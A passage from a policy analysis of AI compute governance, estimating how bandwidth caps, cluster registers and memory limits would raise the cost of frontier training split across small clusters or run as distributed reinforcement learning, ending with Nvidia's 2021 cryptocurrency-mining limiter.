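These figures deserve some caution because Lucid Computing wants to sell systems of this kind and says that an AI system generated the cost analysis. The multiple could also fall to about 25 if the operator could decide which pods each router served, so the company recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reassign them regularly. Raising the cap lowers the multiple proportionally, from 370 to 37 at 10 gigabits a second.

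The calculation covers only models too large to train in a single pod. Lucid Computing acknowledges this, but says the cap and router would still prevent operators from training smaller models efficiently across several pods. That looks too optimistic, because at eight bytes a parameter, a pod's chips could hold a full training copy of a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3. Each pod could then use updates from any other, so random routing would do little to stop the exchange. An update in 4-bit numbers would take about two hours to send at 1 gigabit a second and two more to receive. If the pods computed for 1.4 hours between exchanges, training would take roughly two to four times as long. That is far less than 350 times, though nobody has tested DiLoCo on a model of that size.

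### What lawful users would pay

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple software monitor and limiter for the links would take a few weeks of engineering work and require no new equipment. A limiter counts bytes without reading them, so customers' data can stay encrypted. The main alternative is a network tap, which records what goes in and out of a pod so that inspectors can rerun some of the work on other chips and compare the results. Taps can give stronger evidence, but inspectors need either access to the model and the customers' data or a secure system that holds both.

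The larger drawback is that the cap restricts how people can use the chips. A tight cap restricts image services most. In the prototype, one image request every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a pod that handled 20 requests a second could need nearly 30 megabytes a second. A regulator could give image services a higher cap, but would then have to check that the operator was not using the extra bandwidth for training.

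Changing models would also become slow. Lucid Computing's six-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 terabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. Loading it would take 13 hours at 1 gigabit a second and 69 days at 1 megabyte a second. Companies that update their models often would need a separate, trusted way to load them.

A limit on pod size can also restrict a lawful service. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 describes using a group of 320 chips to generate answers, two and a half times as many as the 128-chip pod in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. DeepSeek could reorganise its service to fit smaller pods, but it would lose some of the efficiency it gained by spreading the model's experts across many chips.

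Lucid Computing's random router makes long conversations take more computation. A service normally keeps the intermediate results from earlier messages on the same chips so that it does not have to process those messages again. With random routing, the next message will usually reach a different pod, which must process the whole conversation from the beginning. In a conversation of ten exchanges with 1,000 tokens each, the pods would process about 55,000 tokens instead of 10,000. AI agents would be affected more, because each web search or program would have to run outside the pod and its result would return as a new request.

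Lucid Computing calls the restrictions on its pods the most burdensome part of its design for developers. The pods could only answer requests. Engineers could not install new software when they needed it, read data directly from storage or debug a program interactively, and the rules would also exclude fine-tuning. The company expects ordinary text services to need only modest changes, but it has not measured how much they would slow down.

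Researchers would have the most trouble, because much of their work is experiments and small training runs that do not fit a serving system. A university training a model across several pods would face the same cap as a company secretly training a frontier model. The university would need separate, unrestricted chips, which a regulator would have to track some other way.

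## A simulated frontier run split among small unregistered clusters

A regulator that exempts some chips from connection limits has to know where those chips are. Most plans for tracking them rely on a register of chip clusters that leaves out the smallest. An operator could divide a training run among many clusters, each too small to require registration. Ansari calls this "compute structuring", after the crime of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

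*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed published estimate of what a frontier run split among small unregistered clusters would cost. Its figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from small experiments to much larger runs.

### A threshold of 16 H100s

The threshold he tested comes from a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Like Rahman, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, open it to monitoring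 and update its register of clusters at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because few private individuals own that many. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would also need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A lower threshold would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but might struggle to find those with fewer than 100.

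The draft already forbids splitting a run. It treats chips in different places as one cluster if their owner has networked them to work together, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. But an inspector who found one small node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the owner could deny it.

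This threshold is a rule for owners that no chip enforces, but the operator faces much the same engineering problem as with a fixed set of 16 chips that has an ordinary internet connection. In both cases the chips run at full speed and the losses come from the slow links between groups, so Rahman's efficiency estimates apply to both. His conclusions about secrecy apply only to the register, because a limit built into hardware works even if inspectors never find the chips. The estimates are also of little use for caps on speed or quotas of operations, because those let the operator put all its chips in one building.

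Sixteen is a very strict threshold. The 2023 US executive order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, more than 6,000 times higher. A single cluster just below that speed could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation, so its owner would not need to split the run.

### From arithmetic done to a model's worth

Rahman assumes that each node has no more than 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit internet connection, and that the run can last about two years. The nodes train with DiLoCo. The simulator first calculates how much arithmetic the chips do, then applies two corrections:

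local-equivalent compute = arithmetic done × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is the arithmetic that an ordinary cluster would need to make the same progress with the same model. The efficiency factor η is the product of four smaller factors, one for each source of loss:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factor η_H accounts for the arithmetic wasted when nodes synchronise only once every H steps. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α falls as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the arithmetic. Compression causes a smaller loss. Rahman takes η_comp as 0.99 when the nodes shrink their updates 150-fold, based on the results from Covenant-72B.

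The number of model copies matters most. η_rep, the factor for the loss from averaging the copies, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 in his runs. The last factor, η_act, applies only if several nodes share one copy of the model. Those nodes must compress the results that pass between layers to send them over the internet, and the compression makes training less accurate.

The second correction, χ, accounts for the limited size of the model a small node can hold. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. A small model gains less and less from additional text, so with a large compute budget it is better to train a larger one. Rahman measures this loss with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for balancing a model's size against its training data. If χ is 0.5, an ordinary cluster training a model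 of the ideal size could match the result with half the local-equivalent compute.

### The cost of each target

Rahman searched for the cheapest hardware that would reach each compute target within the time limit. The targets are measured in local-equivalent compute, before the correction for model size. Four of them match the published or estimated training compute of existing models.

| Target, FLOP | Nodes | η | χ | 1 ÷ (η × χ) | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
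|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3×10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.7 | 3.3×10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 6.4×10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 10.5 | 7.8×10^24 | $91.3 million |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6×10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 8.1 | 1.9×10^25 | $2.32 billion |
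| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.80 billion |

The hardware cost includes servers and networking equipment but not electricity, buildings or staff. Electricity would add little, about $107 million over two years for the 75,000 H100s in the largest run, assuming one kilowatt per chip and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Splitting contributes little to the 10^24 run. By the treaty's figures, one permitted cluster could reach the banned level in two years, and the operator in Rahman's simulation only adds a second cluster.

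The fifth column shows how many times as much arithmetic the split run needs to produce an equally good model, the factor k in the cost multiple. It climbs to 20 for the Llama-sized run, then drops to 8 because the simulator changes the design of the run. In the smaller runs, every node holds a full copy of the model, and with 625 nodes, averaging so many copies wastes most of the work. In the two largest runs, pairs of nodes share each copy and synchronise every 3 steps instead of every 19, so the copies drift apart less and η rises again.

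In this design, the two nodes in a pair must constantly exchange results over a 100-megabit line, so their chips spend most of the time waiting. η and χ don't account for this lost time. Rahman's published figures imply that the chips work at about 40% of their peak speed in the first five runs and at less than 3% in the last two.

At Rahman's prices, an ordinary H100 cluster running for the same two years at 40% utilisation would cost about $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP. A model worth 2.1×10^25 FLOP would therefore need about $21 million of hardware. The split run uses $3.8 billion, about 180 times as much. When idle time is counted this way, the cost multiple rises steadily, from 1.3 for the first target to about 5 for 10^25, 36 for the Llama-sized run and 120 for the GPT-5-sized one. The Llama-sized run's multiple is 36 instead of 20 because its cheapest nodes use older A100s, which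 have no fast 8-bit mode.

Larger budgets therefore buy very little. Between the 10^25 run and the 10^26 run, spending rises 124-fold while the quality-adjusted compute only triples.

Rahman considers χ too harsh on moderate overtraining, meaning training a model on somewhat more text than the formula recommends. Developers do this deliberately because a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers use it. Answering requests over a model's life takes within about a factor of ten as much arithmetic as training it, so savings there can outweigh a less efficient training run. This is a good reason to discount χ for the 10^25 run, which uses seven times the recommended data and would have a cost multiple of about 3 without χ. It is a weaker reason for the 10^26 run, which uses 51 times the recommended data and would still have a multiple of about 38 without χ.

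For $3.8 billion, the operator could train a model with the equivalent of about as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model would probably be better than GPT-4 because the operator could use newer methods and data, but rivals could use them too. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 24 times as much compute, a gap of about two years at the recent growth rate of frontier runs. It also estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5×10^26 FLOP, seven times the split run's equivalent, but marks that figure as speculative.

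MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with a reason to develop frontier AI. That seems right for runs up to 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, a developer might be able to afford the hardware, but the resulting model would be poor.

Rahman matches his three round-number compute targets to the draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The two laws allow models above their thresholds but add obligations. The EU requires safety evaluations above 10^25 FLOP, and California requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26, with penalties of up to $1 million. No company would spend $3.8 billion on hidden hardware to avoid those obligations. The estimates are more relevant to a ban, where an operator has no legal alternative.

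### The price of a slower connection

Rahman also varied the speed of the internet connection for the 10^25 run:

| Connection, megabits a second | Nodes | Steps between synchronisations | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 2 | $12.9 million | 5.7×10^24 |
| 300 | 23 | 7 | $18.6 million | 4.5×10^24 |
| 100 | 34 | 19 | $30.7 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 30 | 168 | 61 | $118.6 million | 6.2×10^24 |
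| 10 | 3,082 | 4 | $2.79 billion | 9.5×10^24 |

With a gigabit connection, the nodes can synchronise every other step, and η is 0.82. At 100 megabits they have to synchronise less often, and η falls to 0.37. The run costs the same on the average American connection as it does at 100 megabits, and about $4 million more on the average Chinese one. Latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes thousands of times longer.

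The cost rises sharply when the connection slows from 30 to 10 megabits. In the cheapest design at 10 megabits, two nodes share each copy, and the chips run at less than half a percent of their peak speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a slightly lower cap of 8 megabits for links between nodes, so Rahman's result supports the view that such a cap would make a large split run very expensive. But he assumes 150-fold compression by default, and stronger compression would reduce the cost.

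Rahman rejects capping internet bandwidth as a remedy. A fast connection costs almost nothing next to hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, and internet providers have too many customers to audit. Slowing everyone's home connection would be politically unacceptable. These objections don't apply to a cap built into the node.

He also doubts that internet providers could spot the traffic, because the data is encrypted and a 10^25 run can use less than 40 megabits a second per node, within the range of an ordinary household connection. However, cutting the traffic from 100 to 30 megabits a second to attract less attention nearly quadruples the hardware cost.

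Rahman estimates that splitting a 10^25 run at 100 megabits would cost about three times as much as ordinary training, before correcting for model size. He uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the arithmetic needed for a given result threefold each year, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. At those rates, about one year of better algorithms or three and a half years of cheaper chips would offset the extra cost. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the highest rate, better algorithms would offset the extra cost in just over three months.

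Openly trained models would improve at the same rate, so the operator would still be behind its rivals. That lag does little to help a government trying to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. A treaty that slowed research would make the penalty last longer. Rahman assumes that algorithms would then improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%, which lengthens the one year to 2.7 years and the three and a half years to about 19.

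### Beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. His two smallest simulated runs use no more than 16 copies, but their models are much larger than those in the experiments. The 10^25 run has 34 copies, about twice the experimental maximum, and the 10^26 run has 2,353, almost 150 times that maximum.

Rahman describes his extrapolations as mostly pessimistic, and for medium-sized runs they are. Training with 34 copies would take about twice the arithmetic of ordinary training under Epoch AI's rule for the extra arithmetic that more copies require, and 2.7 times under Rahman's η. For the 2,353 copies in the largest run, Rahman's model gives the lower figure, 2.5 times compared with 4.5 under Epoch AI's rule. Epoch AI's rule rests on little evidence too, but the comparison suggests that the η for the largest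 run could easily be too high.

Rahman acknowledges that his estimates are least certain for runs in which several nodes share a copy of the model. With eight nodes to a copy and cautious assumptions about compression, η_act would fall to about 0.56. At 2,000 nodes, the quality-adjusted compute would be 49% lower than his best estimate.

He treats Covenant-72B as confirmation of the simulator because it came out after he had built the simulator's first version. The run shows that strong compression works on a large model, but it is weaker evidence about lost efficiency. It had about 17 participants in each round, so it did not test hundreds of copies.

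The simulator may underestimate the time that nodes need to exchange updates. The interval between synchronisations is 18 steps in the 2-node run and 19 in the 34-node run, so each node's simulated traffic seems to hardly depend on the number of nodes. At 100 megabits a second, one compressed update for a model with 160 billion parameters takes about six minutes to download. If each node had to download every other node's update, as participants did in the Covenant run, the 33 downloads would take more than three hours. Merging the updates on a central server would only partly help.

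The assumed utilisation of 40% also looks optimistic. Most of the runs in the table use 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek achieved only 17% of the 8-bit peak when it trained V3. At that rate, the 10^25 run would need well over twice as many nodes, and the extra copies would lower η further.

### Two years of training and 235 trillion tokens

The time limit comes from a simple model by Epoch AI. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer who trains for too long will lose to one who starts later with better resources. The longest sensible run, in years, is

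T = 1 ÷ (h + s + i),

where h, s and i are the growth rates of chip price-performance, algorithms and spending. (Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.) With today's rates, T is 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that a treaty slows all three.

Two years is therefore a reasonable limit under a treaty that works fairly well, but not today. A longer run also gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it. Rahman argues that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds by wide margins. That can't be true of the runs in his table, which are the cheapest that reach their targets in two years. In six months, the 34 nodes of the 10^25 run would reach only about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, and the two nodes of the smallest run would stay well below the treaty's ban. To reach the same targets in six months, an operator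 would have to buy several times as much hardware.

Data may be a more serious obstacle. Rahman assumes that the operator never has to repeat any text, and says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. His own figures imply more. Since η is 0.39, the chips in the 10^26 run do about 2.5×10^26 FLOP of arithmetic on a model with 180 billion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is

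2.5×10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.8×10^11) ≈ 2.35×10^14 tokens,

or 235 trillion. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion. The operator would have to repeat the same text several times, which teaches a model less each time, and neither η nor χ includes this loss. The 10^25 run needs about 28 trillion tokens, so data would be much less of a problem for an operator with the resources of a leading developer.

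### A limit on memory

Chips with a lot of memory for their speed are useful for a split run. Fifty A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. A node of 50 A100s can train a model with about 250 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion for 16 H100s, so the operator loses less to χ.

Rahman therefore proposed registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. Scher and colleagues have since added this test to their draft treaty. Rahman estimates that an operator would then need about five times as many nodes to train an equally good model, and that a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50% more. When MIRI announced the change a month earlier, it estimated that the cost of a frontier-scale run would nearly double.

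The new test would not affect every run. Rahman's cheapest designs for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. The 10^25 FLOP designs also use these nodes when connections run at 300 megabits or 1 gigabit a second, so an operator with fast internet would pay nothing extra.

Rahman expects the memory limit to impose little burden on lawful users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But a newer server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes and the speed of 18 H100s, so its owner would have to register it for both its memory and its speed.

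Barnett suggests that governments could lower the maximum size of unregistered clusters if the memory limit proved too weak, though this would require more difficult and intrusive tracking. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold. They also warn that if algorithms became three times better each year, governments would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep the same level of control. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 within three years. This is one reason their treaty would restrict AI research as well as hardware.

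### Finding the nodes

Rahman thinks governments would have more success tracking chips than watching internet traffic. Owners would report every purchase, transfer and disposal to a central register. Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering coded messages from servers at known locations, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped answering, the authorities would know something was wrong. But many chips already in use can't prove their location this way.

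A register would need to be nearly complete. The 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s, less than 0.4% of the frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. A register that covered 99% of those chips would leave out enough for two such runs, and the 10^25 run needs only 544 chips.

Informants could fill some of the gaps. A split run needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at many sites, and any of them could report it. Rahman models rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. He reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. He expects rewards to work well against private operators but poorly against governments, whose staff are harder for a foreign programme to reach.

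Short-notice inspections could expose a whole network, because one node may contain evidence of the others. Inspectors would need to visit several suspected sites at once. Newer training methods can continue after losing some nodes, so closing nodes one at a time might not stop the run.

All these measures work best against operations with many sites and large purchases. MIRI argued that an operator could not keep a split run secret because the run would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Rahman's largest run has 4,706 nodes, and the 10^25 run has 34, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit. The 10^24 run, which would already violate the treaty, needs only two nodes with 32 H100s in total. A handful of people could maintain them, and the $1.6 million purchase would be easy to miss.

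## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning spread over separate machines

Rahman simulated pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most machines in this stage only run the model and need little contact with each other. A limit that permits inference (running a finished model) but restricts training may therefore fail to restrict much of this work.

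### Generate, score, update

One step of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The model generates several attempts, or rollouts, at each of many tasks, such as mathematics problems.
2. A program scores the rollouts, for example by checking the answer or running the code.
3. The training machines adjust the model's parameters, also called weights, to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
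4. The machines that generate rollouts load the new weights and start again.

Generating rollouts is ordinary inference, in which a machine takes the weights and a task and returns text. Machines working on different tasks don't need to exchange anything with each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that the model may run 1,000 times for each weight update. The machines can therefore work for a long time between updates. Rollouts don't necessarily take 1,000 times as much arithmetic as updates, because the model runs once for every token it writes but can learn from many tokens at once.

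### The INTELLECT-2 run

In 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, ran reinforcement learning over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training on mathematics and programming, starting from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. Outside contributors generated the rollouts on their own machines, while Prime Intellect updated the weights on a central cluster.

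Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 tasks, and the trainer made eight updates from them. It then sent the 62 gigabytes of new weights to the contributors through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average, an effective speed of about 590 megabits a second. The contributors sent back much less data. Even if every rollout had been 10,000 tokens long, their text would have totaled about 80 megabytes at two bytes a token.

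After the weights arrived, the contributors needed another 22 to 29 minutes to supply enough checked rollouts for the next batch. The whole cycle took 36 to 43 minutes, about as long as two training steps. The trainer avoided waiting by training on rollouts from older weights, normally those from two steps earlier.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, or about 80% of the total. This ratio is surprisingly high because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so the contributors would have had to generate at least 12 tokens for every one the trainer used. The team did discard many rollouts, including any group in which every answer got the same score, but the ratio may also partly reflect the capacity of the contributors' chips.

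The finished model was only slightly better than the one they started with:

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is worth less than one problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the cause could be a general weakness of reinforcement learning rather than the distance between machines. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. They did not train the same model on an ordinary cluster for comparison, so the run can't be used to calculate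 how many times more distributed training costs. The run is better evidence that the machines can be kept busy over the internet.

### How old the weights can be

Before the main run, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated with weights up to four steps old. Its scores rose as quickly as those of a model trained on fresh rollouts.

*DORA* (2026) describes a system that allowed rollouts up to three steps old. On problems of equal difficulty, rollouts one step old were as good as fresh ones. Older rollouts looked worse before accounting for difficulty only because hard problems take longer to answer, which gives the weights more time to change. This result compares the quality of the answers, not of the models trained on them.

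*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied the number of updates between deliveries of new weights and found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Waiting ten times as long required updates about a tenth of the size, and training at higher rates eventually collapsed. An operator with slow links can therefore keep its chips busy, but its model can still learn more slowly because of the delay.

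### How much of a frontier run is rollouts

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, and Epoch AI calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, provides one of the few first-hand figures. It reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training, mostly a 20-fold expansion of reinforcement learning, used more compute than pretraining the base model. But because Cursor specialises in programming, it may have more reason to use its compute this way than a company building a general model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, report that leading developers are concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning, but they do not give its share of compute in the public part of their article.

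Research on how much compute to give reinforcement learning is still small-scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew, but the model had only 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) suggests, on theoretical grounds, that the share need not keep rising with the budget.

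*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts take over 70% of reinforcement learning time. Generating text during rollouts uses chips inefficiently, so Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. Rollouts can therefore take up most of the chip-hours without doing most of the arithmetic.

Cursor has since spread rollouts across continents for a much larger model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts and collected new weights from cloud storage, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. That gain is far larger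 than INTELLECT-2's, though some of it came from extra pretraining.

### What a limit on training would still restrain

If a limit leaves inference alone, the unrestricted part of a run is

rollouts' share of the run = reinforcement learning's share × rollouts' share of reinforcement learning.

Suppose rollouts are 80% of reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, and the limit makes everything else cost 100 times as much:

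| Reinforcement learning's share | Rollouts' share of the run | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 96 |
| 32% | 26% | 75 |
| 50% | 40% | 60 |
| 100% (pretraining already done) | 80% | 21 |

Even when half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the limit still raises the cost 60-fold, because pretraining needs synchronisation. Low-communication methods reduce that need but do not remove it. Running rollouts on restricted chips helps an operator more if it also has some unrestricted chips, because it can save those for the other work. If rollouts took 40% of the compute, the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would need about 17,000 unrestricted H100s instead of 29,000.

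An operator can avoid pretraining by starting from a published model, as INTELLECT-2 and Cursor's Composer 2 largely did, but then depends on someone else to release a strong enough one. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### Sending new weights through a cap

The machines that generate rollouts also need new weights regularly, and a cap on link bandwidth can slow their delivery. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SparseRL-Sync* that sending weights usually takes far more bandwidth than sending rollouts and can become the main bottleneck between data centres. Jiang and colleagues found that sending a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes.

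But Jiang and colleagues found that each update changed only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored numbers in six models. Most adjustments are too small to register in the 16-bit format used for inference. Hu and colleagues sent only the changes, which made deliveries 60 to 101 times smaller for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. The receiving machines still got exactly the same weights as they would from a full delivery, so this compression does not reduce quality. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2 and reduced each delivery to "a handful of gigabytes".

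The table compares Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed hard cap of 1 megabyte a second with Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit. The assumed reduction is 100-fold for the 671-billion-parameter model and 50-fold for INTELLECT-2, whose eight updates per step would change more numbers. The assumed figure for Composer 2 is 5 gigabytes.

| Delivery | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
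|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, all weights | 62 GB | 17 hours | 8 minutes |
| INTELLECT-2, changes only | 1.2 GB | 21 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 671 billion parameters, all weights | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 3 hours |
| 671 billion parameters, changes only | 13 GB | 3.7 hours | 2 minutes |
| Composer 2, changes only | 5 GB | 1.4 hours | 40 seconds |

The tighter cap would have stopped INTELLECT-2 as Prime Intellect ran it, because each delivery would have taken 17 hours and each training step took about 22 minutes. If the trainer sent only the changes, a delivery would take about one step. For the 671-billion-parameter model, a delivery would take 3.7 hours, or about ten steps of that length, well beyond the four that Jaghouar and colleagues tested. The operator would probably have to accept slower learning or make fewer, larger updates. The gigabit cap would hardly matter in either case.

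A regulator would also need to be careful with any exception that lets a trusted server load models at full speed. Machines that generate rollouts only need to receive new weights often and send out text, so the exception would help them unless the regulator also limited how often a model could change.

### When one trainer is not enough

A bandwidth cap has a stronger effect if the operator has to spread the trainer itself over several groups of chips. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 90% of the time while training a 7-billion-parameter model, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges:

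| Connection | Full exchange | Compressed exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer to rollout machines | 20 gigabits a second | 0.2 |
| Between trainers, using DiLoCo | 44 gigabits a second | 2.6 |

The compressed exchange between trainers still needs 13 times as much bandwidth as sending new weights to the rollout machines. At 1 megabyte a second, the exchange would take half an hour for every 50 seconds of computing. Exchanging data less often would reduce the wait, but with the same risk to quality as in pretraining.

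An operator can avoid this by keeping the trainer inside one group. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has enough memory to train a model the size of Composer 2, if Lucid Computing's figure of eight bytes a parameter is right. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, one such rack could use the rollouts from four or five others, about 400 chips in total. At 20% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, those chips would do about 1.7×10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, half as much as DeepSeek-V3's main training stage.

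The run's total compute grows with the share spent on rollouts. If rollouts took 20 times as much compute as training, the same rack could use the output of 20 others, and the run would reach about 6.5×10^24 FLOP. But spending half of a 10^26 FLOP budget on reinforcement learning would still take about eight such training racks, or about 30 at INTELLECT-2's ratio of rollout to training compute, and they would have to synchronise under the cap.

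## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021–2022

A cap on links does little to restrict work that needs few links, such as generating rollouts. A chip could instead detect the restricted kind of work and slow it down. Nvidia tried this in 2021 with gaming cards that slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a feature it called Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

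Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid people to repeat a calculation called hashing. A miner's income depended on speed, measured in millions of hashes a second (MH/s). Gaming cards were good at this work, and when Ethereum's price rose sharply, miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that it would limit Ethereum mining on its next card, the RTX 3060. According to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the card's driver (the software that lets a computer control it) would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50%. Notebookcheck put the limited speed at 25 megahashes per second, compared with 45 to 50 without the limiter.

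Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, but it also had commercial reasons. It was launching a line of mining-only cards, which sold for higher prices, as Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. Miners also could not resell these cards to gamers after a crash, as they had done with gaming cards in 2018, when cheap used cards flooded the market. But without a limiter, miners had little reason to want the mining-only cards. The fastest one ran at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, against 98 MH/s and 224 watts for the RTX 3080, a gaming card, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. Halving the RTX 3080's mining speed would put it well behind the mining card.

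Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because, as Smith explains, it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, unlike games and most other computing. He had not seen the limiter slow any other work on the RTX 3060. Miners could not disguise the calculation by changing it, because the network accepted only results from the standard algorithm.

Nvidia did not limit the mining of most other cryptocurrencies. In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Nvidia will not reduce 3060 ti 3070 3080 3090 eth mining*, the company said these currencies added little to demand for its cards and that "this cannot change quickly".

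The limiter made mining less profitable but not unprofitable. In March 2021, an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). At that rate, a card bought at the list price of $329 would pay for itself in 66 days. At half the profit, it would take a little over four months.

### From the first cards to the full unlock

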